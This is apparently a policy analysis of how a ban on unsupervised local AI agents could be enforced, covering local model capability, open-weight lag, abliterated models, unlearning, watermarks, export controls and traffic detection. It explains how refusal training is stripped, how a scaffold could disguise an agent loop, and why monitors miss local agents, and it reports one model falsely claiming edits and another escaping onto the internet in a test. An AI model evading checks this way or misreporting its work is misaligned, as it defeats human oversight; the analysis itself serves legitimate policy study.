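The leading hosted models in the December comparison succeeded 80 to 100% of the time. So within four months, local models went from failing every attempt to roughly matching the hosted models on this task. By September, models a third of the size did nearly as well.

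The December zeros cover only models that ran comfortably on the laptop. Qwen 3 Coder 30B succeeded seven times out of ten that month, but Couch judged it far too slow to work with. A programmer can sensibly reject a model for being slow, but an enforcer should still consider it because an unattended agent can work all night. Part of the improvement between December and April was therefore in speed.

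*8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding* (Couch, 2026) describes how the small models failed in September. Granite 3B looked through files but never tried to edit one. In most attempts it still reported that it had made the change. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen wrote out a proposed function without opening the folder. Ornith, one of the two partial successes, made 270 tool calls over its ten attempts. Many of its edits were badly broken, but it often kept running tests until it had repaired them. In one of its two failures, Granite 8B ran for 59 minutes and left a file that R could not read.

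These results come from one simple task, and ten attempts are few. A model with a true success rate of 60% would succeed in at least nine of ten attempts about 5% of the time. One task is also not enough to rank models. GPT-5.4, a much stronger hosted model, succeeded only five times out of ten when Couch set its reasoning to the minimum. A 90% success rate on a small edit does not carry over to large jobs, because the chance of a mistake grows with every step.

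Couch found that Gemma could handle small, dull jobs and keep a programmer working through a flight of a couple of hours, but it was not nearly as good a partner as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and constantly needed interrupting and steering. This need for supervision may matter more for an autonomy ban than the model's score, because a model that a person must correct every few minutes is closer to a tool than to the unsupervised agent the ban is meant to stop.

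Raschka's tests used more tasks but fewer attempts. In the first test, the model only had to choose the right next action for each of five programming problems. Qwen3.6 got three right, a score Raschka calls "usable but not fully reliable for autonomous tool use". North Mini Code, a model of similar size from the Canadian company Cohere, got one right. The much smaller Gemma 4 E2B got none, mainly because it picked the wrong tool or asked for information it already had.

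The results improved when Raschka put the models in complete scaffolds and let them work through five tasks. In Qwen Code, Alibaba's scaffold, Qwen3.6 and North Mini Code each solved four. In Anthropic's Claude Code, both solved all five. Qwen3.6 also did better in OpenAI's Codex than in its own developer's scaffold. Five tasks are too few to say which scaffold is best, and passing a test does not mean the code is good. Still, the same weights did better or worse depending on the ordinary software around them. This is a problem for any regulator who wants to certify a model as too weak to be an agent, since somebody can write a better scaffold afterwards.

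Both testers like running local models, so they have a reason to notice when the models become good enough. Raschka still does most of his daily work with hosted models, and Couch recommends local ones mainly to people who have a good laptop and would like to save money. Coding is also an unusually favourable test, because developers train models heavily for it and the agent can check its own work by running the program. An agent that books travel or negotiates with a seller cannot check its work this way, and neither set of tests covers such tasks.

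### How far local models lag behind

The gap between open models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, is usually measured in months, from when a closed model first reached a score to when an open model matched it. Its length depends heavily on whether the open model has to fit on one GPU.

In the standard estimate, from August 2025, Somala and Emberson compared the best open models that would fit on a leading gaming GPU with the best models of any kind. The open models lagged by an average of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and a little over 7 months on two sets of exam-style questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The average lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

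That estimate is now more than a year old, but Epoch AI's later scores allow a rough update. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, scored 144.9, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3, which suggests a lag of about ten months. Uncertainty in the scores could shift this by several months either way. The lag fits reasonably well with Couch's impression in April 2026 that Gemma 4 was about as usable for coding as Claude Sonnet 4 had been when Anthropic released it in May 2025.

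The largest open models are closer to the frontier. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated their average lag at about three months. Edwards and Emberson found a four-month lag for January to May 2026, with a gap in score similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, based on a different index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. A model's lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better one, so estimates made just after a big release look smaller. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

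Several groups have measured cybersecurity separately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025, the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

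*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) gives that lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They found that both models could build complete, working attacks on software without human help. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 also built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

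None of these cybersecurity results is for a model that runs on a laptop. Raschka calls even GLM-5.2 too large for consumer hardware, so running such a model would require rented servers or an expensive cluster. If the general pattern holds for hacking, models that fit on one GPU should be several months further behind, but none of these researchers has measured that gap.

### Why the real gap may be wider

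Somala and Emberson warn that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. If they do, the lag in everyday use would be longer than the lag in scores. This can happen without cheating, because training on many questions like those in public tests will raise the score more than general ability.

Most benchmarks also test one answer at a time, while an agent has to make many good choices in a row. Two models that get 99% and 98% of single steps right score almost the same, but the first would complete a hundred independent steps without a mistake 37% of the time and the second 13%.

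AISI's results give some support to this. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the long simulated attack it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months earlier. AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks to test on and could not tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they planned badly. Either way, the short-task scores alone would have overstated DeepSeek's ability as an agent.

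Some errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Somala and Emberson considered only models that fit entirely in a GPU's memory, and including slower or more heavily compressed models would modestly shrink the gap they estimated. These errors seem smaller than those from short benchmarks, so a person who relies on a laptop agent for long unsupervised work is probably more than ten months behind someone using the best hosted model.

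However, the lag in months between local and frontier models is a poor guide to what a ban has to deal with, because many uses don't require the best model. Spam, simple fraud and routine office work need only an agent reliable enough for the job. In December 2025, Couch found no local model that ran comfortably and could finish one small edit. Nine months later, an 8-billion-parameter model of about 4 GB finished it four times out of five.

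## Controlling the supply of model weights

Before anyone can run a local agent, the weights have to get from a developer to a hosting site and from there to a private computer. If a government could stop them on the way, it would deal mostly with companies it can identify and would not have to look inside people's homes. A developer can decide not to publish the weights and a host can delete them, but neither can remove a copy that somebody has already saved.

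### Before release

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can publish a closed model later but cannot close one it has published. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese company Z.ai produced the framework jointly. It recommends full release for models whose risks are broadly acceptable, staged or restricted release for riskier ones, and no release for the most dangerous. It also recommends that developers judge a model by the worst that a well-funded group could get out of it after fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then to other users through the company's servers, and finally by publishing the weights.

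A law could make such a procedure compulsory and let a regulator refuse permission. The United States has instead made its new review of frontier models voluntary, and the review reportedly exempts US companies' open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the exemption short-sighted. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt it from the same testing.

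A US licensing law might also conflict with the First Amendment. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that courts treat computer code as protected speech and would be very skeptical of any rule requiring permission to publish it. But people can't read a file of weights as they can the source code they write. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system.

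A regulator enforcing an autonomy ban would have a harder job than one testing for knowledge of biological weapons, because almost any capable model can run as an agent and the regulator would have to refuse nearly all of them. Tse and colleagues offer little help because they leave loss of control out of their framework. They see no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely than closed release does. A supporter of the ban could reply that nobody can switch off a published model, whereas a company can switch off one it hosts. That argument is good for a highly capable system but much weaker for an 8-billion-parameter model that fails at one in five small edits.

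### Hosting sites and private copies

Most people get open weights from a few websites, of which Hugging Face is the largest. MacCarthy thinks this makes a ban on dangerous models enforceable, because people would have to download the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on rented servers, and US law can reach the companies that provide either service. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about guns, and that governments have banned guns to good effect.

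The comparison with guns is weak because a file is far easier to copy than a gun. A 100-megabit connection can download a 13.5 GB model in 18 minutes, and a cheap USB stick can hold it. People can also share models without a hosting company. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them as a torrent, which lets users download files directly from one another's computers. If a million people have a copy of a model when a government bans it, and 99% of them delete it, the remaining 10,000 can still supply everyone else.

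When one site deletes a model, users often upload it to another. Under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned image generators that imitate real people. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A law that covered every large host would work better than pressure on one of them.

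MacCarthy's more modest claim, that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them unattractive, is more convincing. Most people do not use torrents from strangers, and a business that did would have a lot to lose. If an autonomy ban is meant to keep agents from becoming normal in homes and offices, controlling the hosts of model weights could achieve a good part of that, but it would do little to stop someone who wants an agent for a crime.

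Hosts could also record who downloads what. Tse and colleagues regard identity checks at hosting platforms as one of the main controls left after a model's release. Some developers already make people log in before they can download a model, but anyone who has it can repost it without requiring a login.

### Models with their safety training removed

Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, and the history of that training suggests how long any built-in limit on agents would last. The largest study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "abliterated". By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.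 One user may download the same model many times, so these figures don't measure the number of users. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some of the models may have had a less harmful purpose.

The models suit home computers. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, and more than half the repositories used GGUF, a file format designed for consumer hardware.

Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. For harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing attack, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so the modifications had not obviously broken them,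 although the test did not cover ordinary tasks.

The gap is too large to be an accident, but the exact figures depend on some debatable choices. Sokhansanj counted partial compliance as compliance. Some requests are unsafe only under Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty. One of the five unmodified models, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. GPT-5 graded the answers, but its judgements of whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

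An enforcer would be most interested in who distributes these models. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, and twenty supplied 85.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the first figure for the top 5% of accounts, but the detailed results show that it refers to the top five.) One account, apparently run by a single person, had 1,593 repositories. Closing the top twenty accounts would therefore disrupt the supply for a while, but it would not remove the copies people already have, and many of the account holders are anonymous.

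WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliterating a model means finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights to suppress it. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's protections. Sokhansanj cites one team that used it to strip most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and another that needed 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card.

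### Weights that resist becoming agents

A developer could try to publish weights that answer questions well but fail as agents. The simplest method would be to train the model to refuse to work in a loop, but people could remove this refusal as they remove others. They might not even need to, because the model receives only text, and a scaffold could hide the loop by presenting each step as a separate question, such as "Given these notes, which command would a competent assistant run next?"

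Another method is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a certain ability. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide dangerous knowledge rather than erase it. Researchers have undone leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They also warn that tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

The best results come from leaving the dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted after the researchers had fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this attack needed

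6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or roughly half a day's work for a gaming GPU at full speed. That is impressive compared with ten examples, but a patient hobbyist could go further.

Filtering probably suits biology much better than autonomy. Text about making pathogens is a narrow category, and a model can be useful without it. An agent needs to plan, write code, follow instructions and correct its mistakes, and a model learns these skills from the same manuals, forums and programs that make it a good tool. A developer could leave out recordings of agents at work, but somebody could fine-tune the model on them later. Tse and colleagues point out that filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its input, and a scaffold can include instructions for acting as an agent in that input.

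None of these tests measured resistance to being turned into an agent, so this is a judgement by analogy. Researchers have tried a newer approach that would fit the problem better, confining chosen abilities to separate parts of a network, which the developer could then withhold at release. So far they have shown this only at small scale, and nobody knows whether the ability to act over many steps can be separated this way.

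### What watermarks and fingerprints can trace

If weights will leak anyway, an enforcer might at least want to recognise them later. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in what a model writes. A fingerprint is a feature of the weights or the model's responses that shows which original model a modified copy came from.

In a common watermark design, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, the software picks half the vocabulary at random before each token and nudges the model towards that half. A detector that knows the random choices counts how many tokens come from the favoured half. Ordinary text should give about 50%. If watermarked text gives 60%, then after *T* tokens the excess, in standard deviations, is

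*z* = (0.6*T* − 0.5*T*) / (0.5√*T*) = 0.2√*T*.

A detector with a threshold of *z* = 4, which ordinary text reaches by chance about once in 30,000 times, needs 400 tokens, the length of a long email. A 25-token command or form entry gives *z* = 1, which ordinary text exceeds about 16% of the time. Much of what an agent does consists of such short outputs, and a click contains no text.

The watermark also has to work even if the user doesn't want it. A company that hosts a model can add the watermark as the model generates text, but a home user controls the software that picks each token and can skip this step. Developers can instead train the watermark into the weights, but according to Tse and colleagues, users can remove it by fine-tuning or editing them.

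Fingerprints are more useful because an investigator could use one to show that a renamed file on a hosting site descends from a banned model. Tse and colleagues think that people can defeat such methods with some effort, but that the methods still make anonymous misuse harder. However, everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file, so a fingerprint can identify the model but not the person running it. A host could give each customer a slightly different copy, but this would fail once one customer shared a copy or two customers compared theirs and removed the differences. Watermarks and fingerprints also don't show whether someone used the model as an agent or a tool.

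### Export controls

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) takes the reversal as a sign of how hard it is to restrict one company's models while similar ones are available elsewhere. The day after the order was issued, according to another analysis in *Lawfare*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download it and run it on its own hardware. A similar order to Z.ai a week later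 could not have shut down GLM-5.2 worldwide, because businesses could keep running the copies they had already downloaded.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule could delay the next Chinese open-weight model but does not affect existing ones.

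The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule was the first US rule to restrict exports of model weights, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that it exempted open-weight models. Officials had concluded that the benefits of publishing such weights "currently outweigh the risks".

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing has more control over the future supply than Washington does. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported in July 2026 that China was considering export restrictions that would include these models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft that followed in October, which covers 23 AI technologies and the deployment of restricted models abroad. The draft exempts technology that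 is already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. China has therefore kept the power to stop future releases but has not yet chosen to use it. If it did, the next supplier would be American, since Amazon's Ergo was only about three months behind the best Chinese open model in December. Stopping the supply would therefore require both governments to act.

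In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs call the trend a security risk and name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. They would bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they would also build up American open-weight models to replace them. People who want to run agents at home would then have as much choice as before. The chairs warn that companies would need years to remove the Chinese models. Removing models from home computers would probably be harder, because individuals don't have the lawyers and IT departments that companies do.

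### Making possession a crime

A government that cannot recall weights could make it illegal to have them. This would solve one of the problems with policing conduct, because a prosecutor would need to prove only that the file was on the disk.

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, Senator Josh Hawley proposed the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China, with the same penalties as US export law, up to 20 years in prison. Read literally, it would cover a student who downloads a DeepSeek model. Congress has not passed it. An article in *Just Security* argues that export controls on open-source models would likely be "porous and ineffective". An import ban would also have to stop model files from crossing the border.

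The UK government chose a much narrower target in the Crime and Policing Bill, which it introduced in February 2025. The bill makes it an offence to possess, make or supply an AI tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Such a tool can be a file of weights. The offence is workable because it depends on the tool's intended purpose. General image models are legal, but an ordinary owner has no innocent use for one fine-tuned on abuse images.

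An equivalent offence for autonomy might cover models "made or adapted" to run as agents. But developers now train most leading general models to use tools and work through long tasks, so the offence would also cover models that people use legally. Lawmakers could require proof that the owner meant to run an agent, but prosecutors would then again have to prove what someone did or planned to do at the computer. The British approach would work better against specialised products, such as a model fine-tuned for unattended fraud.

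Enforcing even a broad possession offence would depend on finding the file. Police would come across some copies on computers they had seized for other reasons, but to find the rest they would have to search the devices of people they had no reason to suspect. The threat of a 20-year sentence for a download would probably still deter many people, but the offence would punish curious people much more often than dangerous ones. The law would also have to provide for people who downloaded their copies while doing so was legal.

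### What a restriction would cost

All these measures would take useful software away from people who have no interest in agents. A local model is one of the few ways to use AI without showing a company what you are asking. Sokhansanj's review *Local AI Governance* (2025) describes hospital researchers who use local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports, and lawyers who worry that a cloud service's records could expose confidential work. Sokhansanj also sees value in local models for political activists, since a company or government can log every question put to a central service. Local models work without an internet connection, and no provider can raise their price or withdraw them.

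Tse and colleagues also list benefits for safety. Some research into how models work requires access to the weights, and so does independently checking a developer's claims. Security teams can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own systems, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can fine-tune one for themselves. Z.ai has an interest in this argument because it builds its reputation on open models, but the framework also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that the benefits may outweigh the added risk.

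Even some of the people most worried about AI accept much of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied critics' claims that the company wanted to ban open-weight models. According to *Responsibility follows control*, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and asked for mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter defending open weights. Many of them make money from these models, but their number suggests that a general restriction would meet strong opposition.

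The strength of the case for open weights depends on the model. If a future model could help an untrained person start an epidemic, privacy for lawyers would be a poor reason to publish it, and a regulator could refuse that one release with little loss to everyone else. An autonomy ban cannot be so selective, because it would have to keep even small models from the public, such as Granite 4.2 8B, which anyone can already download in a few minutes.

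## What can be detected from outside the device

Once the weights are on a private computer, an enforcer outside it has to rely on external signs of a running agent. The agent may produce internet traffic, use electricity, emit weak radio signals or leave open a connection that strangers can reach. Who can observe these signs varies a lot. An internet provider carries the traffic of all its customers, while a radio receiver has to be close to one particular machine.

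*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), written for the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, lists such signals, based on a literature review and interviews with 14 specialists in AI, cybersecurity and open-source investigation. The list is meant for detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, mostly from information that investigators can get without special access. An escaped system may behave oddly, but an agent that breaks an autonomy ban may only be answering its owner's email, so the paper's findings about traces apply to a ban better than its findings about odd behaviour. The chapter on traces draws on only four of the interviews, which makes it closer to informed opinion than to measurement.

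### Four ways to deploy an agent

Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four types of deployment by where the agent's reasoning and actions take place.

When a company sets up its own cloud-hosted enterprise agent, the model provider logs each request, and the company's systems log what the agent does with its tools. Outsiders see these detailed records only by accident, for instance when someone leaves a dashboard open to the internet. An embedded agent is part of a software product that a vendor sells to many clients. The vendor holds the full records and shows each client a filtered version. Outsiders see very little in either case, but a government knows which companies to ask for the records.

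A hybrid agent acts on the user's machine but sends requests to a provider, which does the reasoning, so it leaves records in two places. The user's computer records the files opened and programs started, and the requests to the provider cross the public internet.

Bollinger and colleagues describe the external traces of a fully local agent as "close to zero". The agent has no account or bill, and no third party can see its activity. The operating system can record that activity, but reading the record requires access to the machine. The two traces they list for local agents arise only in particular cases, mainly when an agent contributes code to public projects. They add that a complaint from somebody who dealt with the agent may be the only outside record of what it did.

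The table compares the hybrid and local agents, since these are the two that run on consumer hardware.

| Signal | Who could observe it | Hybrid agent | Local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a model provider | The internet provider and the model provider | At every step | None |
| Visits to websites and other services | The internet provider and the services | If the task needs them | If the task needs them |
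| Electricity used by the model | The electricity company | None in the home | Up to several hundred watts |
| Electromagnetic emissions from the model's processor | Someone with a receiver very close by | None in the home | Weak |
| An open model server | Anyone on the internet | None | Only if the owner exposes it |

### Traffic to a model provider

Before a hybrid agent contacts its AI provider, the computer normally looks up the provider's address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. Encryption hides what the agent sends, but the internet service provider can usually see the lookup and the connection. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that watching for this traffic was "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", because a leading model needs at least 8 to 16 data-centre GPUs, and some need 72 or more. Few companies can host such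 a model, and every agent that depends on one has to connect to one of those companies.

This traffic is good evidence that somebody at an address is using a model, but poor evidence that they are running an agent. A person asking questions in a chat window connects to the same companies. A coding assistant that waits for approval at every step sends the same kind of requests as one that never waits. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that developers now use these services so much that traffic volume alone is not a reliable signal.

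The volume is also small. In the run that Raschka logged, the scaffold sent the model about 578,000 tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is

578,000 × 4 ≈ 2.3 million bytes,

or about as much as one photo from a phone. Raschka's model was local, but the same job would send a similar amount of text to a hosted one. Streaming a film takes about a thousand times more data. An internet provider could count requests instead, since an agent makes many in quick succession, but a code editor that suggests the next line as the programmer types does so too.

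Patterns in traffic reveal more than its volume does. *AgentPrint*, the system described in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), analyses encrypted traffic to identify which agent a person is using. Canale and Soulis (2026) report in *Detecting Shadow AI* that it reached an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) cautions that such laboratory results may not hold up as traffic and network conditions change and people adopt defences.

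In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs and tested 13 methods of telling malicious runs, such as hacking, from harmless ones. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but a program that called every run harmless would also have scored 90%, because 189 of the 209 runs in the test were harmless. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless runs.

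Suppose an internet provider had an equally good detector for breaches of the ban and ran it on a million households, 1,000 of which were in breach.

```
violators caught:        1,000 × 17/20     = 850
households wrongly
flagged:                 999,000 × 2/189   ≈ 10,600
share of flags that
are correct:             850 / 11,450      ≈ 7%
```

At the measured false-alarm rate, a detector would flag about twelve innocent households for each guilty one. That rate is based on only two false alarms, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 4%. Even at 0.1%, about half the flags would be wrong. A real detector would also face a harder task than the one Li and colleagues set. All 209 of their runs came from agents and would have broken an autonomy ban, so the test did not measure whether a detector can distinguish an agent's traffic from that of a person using a tool.

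The model provider is much better placed to detect an agent than the internet provider because it can read the requests. Network monitoring would therefore be most useful against foreign providers that refuse to cooperate. A government could order internet companies to block those providers, but the list of addresses would need constant updating. Canale and Soulis's catalogue of services that agents connect to has 184 entries, including intermediaries that resell access to other companies' models. A bigger problem is that strict enforcement against hybrid agents would give people who want to break the ban a reason to switch to local models.

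### Traffic from a local agent

A local agent doesn't contact a model provider, but it still needs the internet for many tasks. The internet provider can see which sites the agent connects to and when. To identify the agent, the provider would have to distinguish this traffic from that of other software in the household, such as a script that checks prices every hour.

Canale and Soulis give a short argument for why this is hard. They describe what an observer can learn about a program *p* as a pair,

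*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*)),

where *β* is its behaviour, such as the number and timing of its connections, and *ι* is the identity of the software and of the services it connects to. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they have the same *β* but different *ι*. A detector that uses only *β* must give the same answer for both, so if one twin is an agent and the other isn't, the detector either misses the agent or flags the innocent program. Their example is an agent that repeatedly contacts a model service and runs commands. If its author replaces the model service with a catalogue of software packages, the result is an ordinary automation script that behaves in exactly the same way.

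The tests also included two simple behavioural rules, which flagged every twin as an agent. These rules used data on which programs were running on the computer, which an internet provider cannot see.

Canale and Soulis call the argument trivial and accept that real agents may differ from real automation in ways that a better detector could learn. For instance, an agent might pause before each action while the model writes. But the argument poses a bigger problem for an enforcer looking for local agents than for the company IT departments they had in mind. Canale and Soulis solve the problem by looking for a connection to a known model service. A local agent has no such connection, so an outside observer has only its behaviour to go on. Some tasks, such as sorting files or drafting documents, need no internet, so the observer can't see even that. The websites an agent visits have access to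 more than the internet provider does, including what the agent types, and can run their own checks.

### Disagreements among the specialists

Several of the specialists who spoke to Bollinger and colleagues doubted that local agents posed much of a near-term threat. A software engineer who builds AI products said that models on hardware costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart" and that their reasoning was "extremely limited". The engineer also expected rising hardware prices to push people towards cloud services, since memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026.

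This was a fair description of local models in December 2025, but Couch's tests show that it was out of date for small programming jobs by April 2026, two months before the study came out. The point about prices is less outdated, but it matters less as small models improve, because someone who already owns a decent laptop doesn't have to buy more memory to run a 4 GB model.

The same engineer thought it pointless to look for technical differences between agents and people, because both use the same devices, browsers and connections: "It will be futile to try and determine the differences between them." This is largely compatible with the view of the director who favoured watching traffic to model providers, since an observer can often tell that a computer has contacted a model without knowing whether a person or a program made the request. The engineer advised treating agents like human suspects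 and looking at whether what they produce is harmful. That is sensible for ordinary crime, but it would leave most of an autonomy ban unenforced, because the ban also forbids harmless activity that an agent carries out without supervision. If police investigated only harmful acts, the ban would mostly add a charge against people they had already caught.

The specialists also disagreed about whether agents would stand out by working around the clock. One suggested they would. Three others, whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed for a separate chapter on behaviour, were sceptical because an agent could easily keep human hours. These three put more trust in a system's output, and would look for work far more thorough than the task requires or great skill applied to a trivial target. These signs might expose an AI system that had escaped control, but they would not appear when an agent runs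 a routine errand, such as renewing its owner's parking permit.

One of the three recommended anomaly detection, which means defining normal behaviour and flagging departures from it. A security engineer who had worked on this for servers and browsers said "we never really succeeded at that", and that hand-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. The engineer's view deserves more weight because it comes from years of attempts. Anomaly detection would probably be even harder on home computers, since people use them for so many different things.

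### Electricity use

An electricity company with smart meters can see how much power each home uses. Data on power use helps to find large data centres, but a local agent uses no more power than many household appliances. A gaming PC might draw about 500 watts while running a model, and a laptop about 50.

```
gaming PC running an agent:    500 W × 8 hours       = 4 kWh
portable heater:               2,000 W × 2 hours     = 4 kWh
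electric car charging:         7,000 W × 35 minutes  ≈ 4 kWh
laptop running an agent:       50 W × 8 hours        = 0.4 kWh
```

Smart meters typically record a home's total electricity use every 15 to 60 minutes, which combines the computer's use with that of the fridge, the lights and everything else. A laptop's use would be indistinguishable within that total. A steady 500 watts through the night might look unusual in some homes, but a dehumidifier or a small heater could produce the same reading. Gaming is even harder to rule out because it uses the same graphics chip, often for hours at a time.

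A meter that took many readings per second could show more detail, perhaps including the rhythm of a model generating text. But the owner might be at the keyboard reading each answer, which the ban allows. To identify a violation, the electricity company would have to know what the text was for.

### Electromagnetic emissions

Processors also give off weak electromagnetic signals that vary with the operations they perform. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) used these signals to work out which words a model was producing. The researchers ran Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer. They placed a magnetic probe on the underside of the circuit board, in line with the processor.

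The researchers had the model output "hello" followed by one of 50 words, mostly about health or other private matters. They made 120,750 recordings, converted them into images showing how the signal's frequencies change over time, and trained an image-recognition network on most of them. On recordings not used in training, the network identified the right word 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. A second network, which chose from the model's whole vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, was right 94.3% of the time for words in its training data. For other words, the correct token was among its top 100 predictions 67% of the time. From the same signals, the researchers could reconstruct the gist of the user's request, including the key word in 88.7% of cases.

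These results matter for privacy because many people run models locally to keep their questions to themselves. But the test conditions were very favourable to an attacker. The researchers fixed the processor's speed, used an electrical signal from the Raspberry Pi to line up the recordings, and always put the key word in the same position. The training and test recordings came from the same collection. Alhalawani and colleagues acknowledge that changes between sessions and in processor speed would make a real attack harder, although they think an attacker could deal with both. They did not test GPUs, and they report results only with the probe at the processor.

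In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) picked up signals from further away, at 25 cm and, through a pane of glass, at 100 cm. They used an RTX 4090 gaming GPU running the same Llama model, and mainly studied how to steal a model's weights. At 100 cm, they could narrow down the value of a single weight, but only with two million recordings and the assumption that they already knew seven other weights. They write that the distant signal is not yet practical to exploit and that metal shielding would block it.

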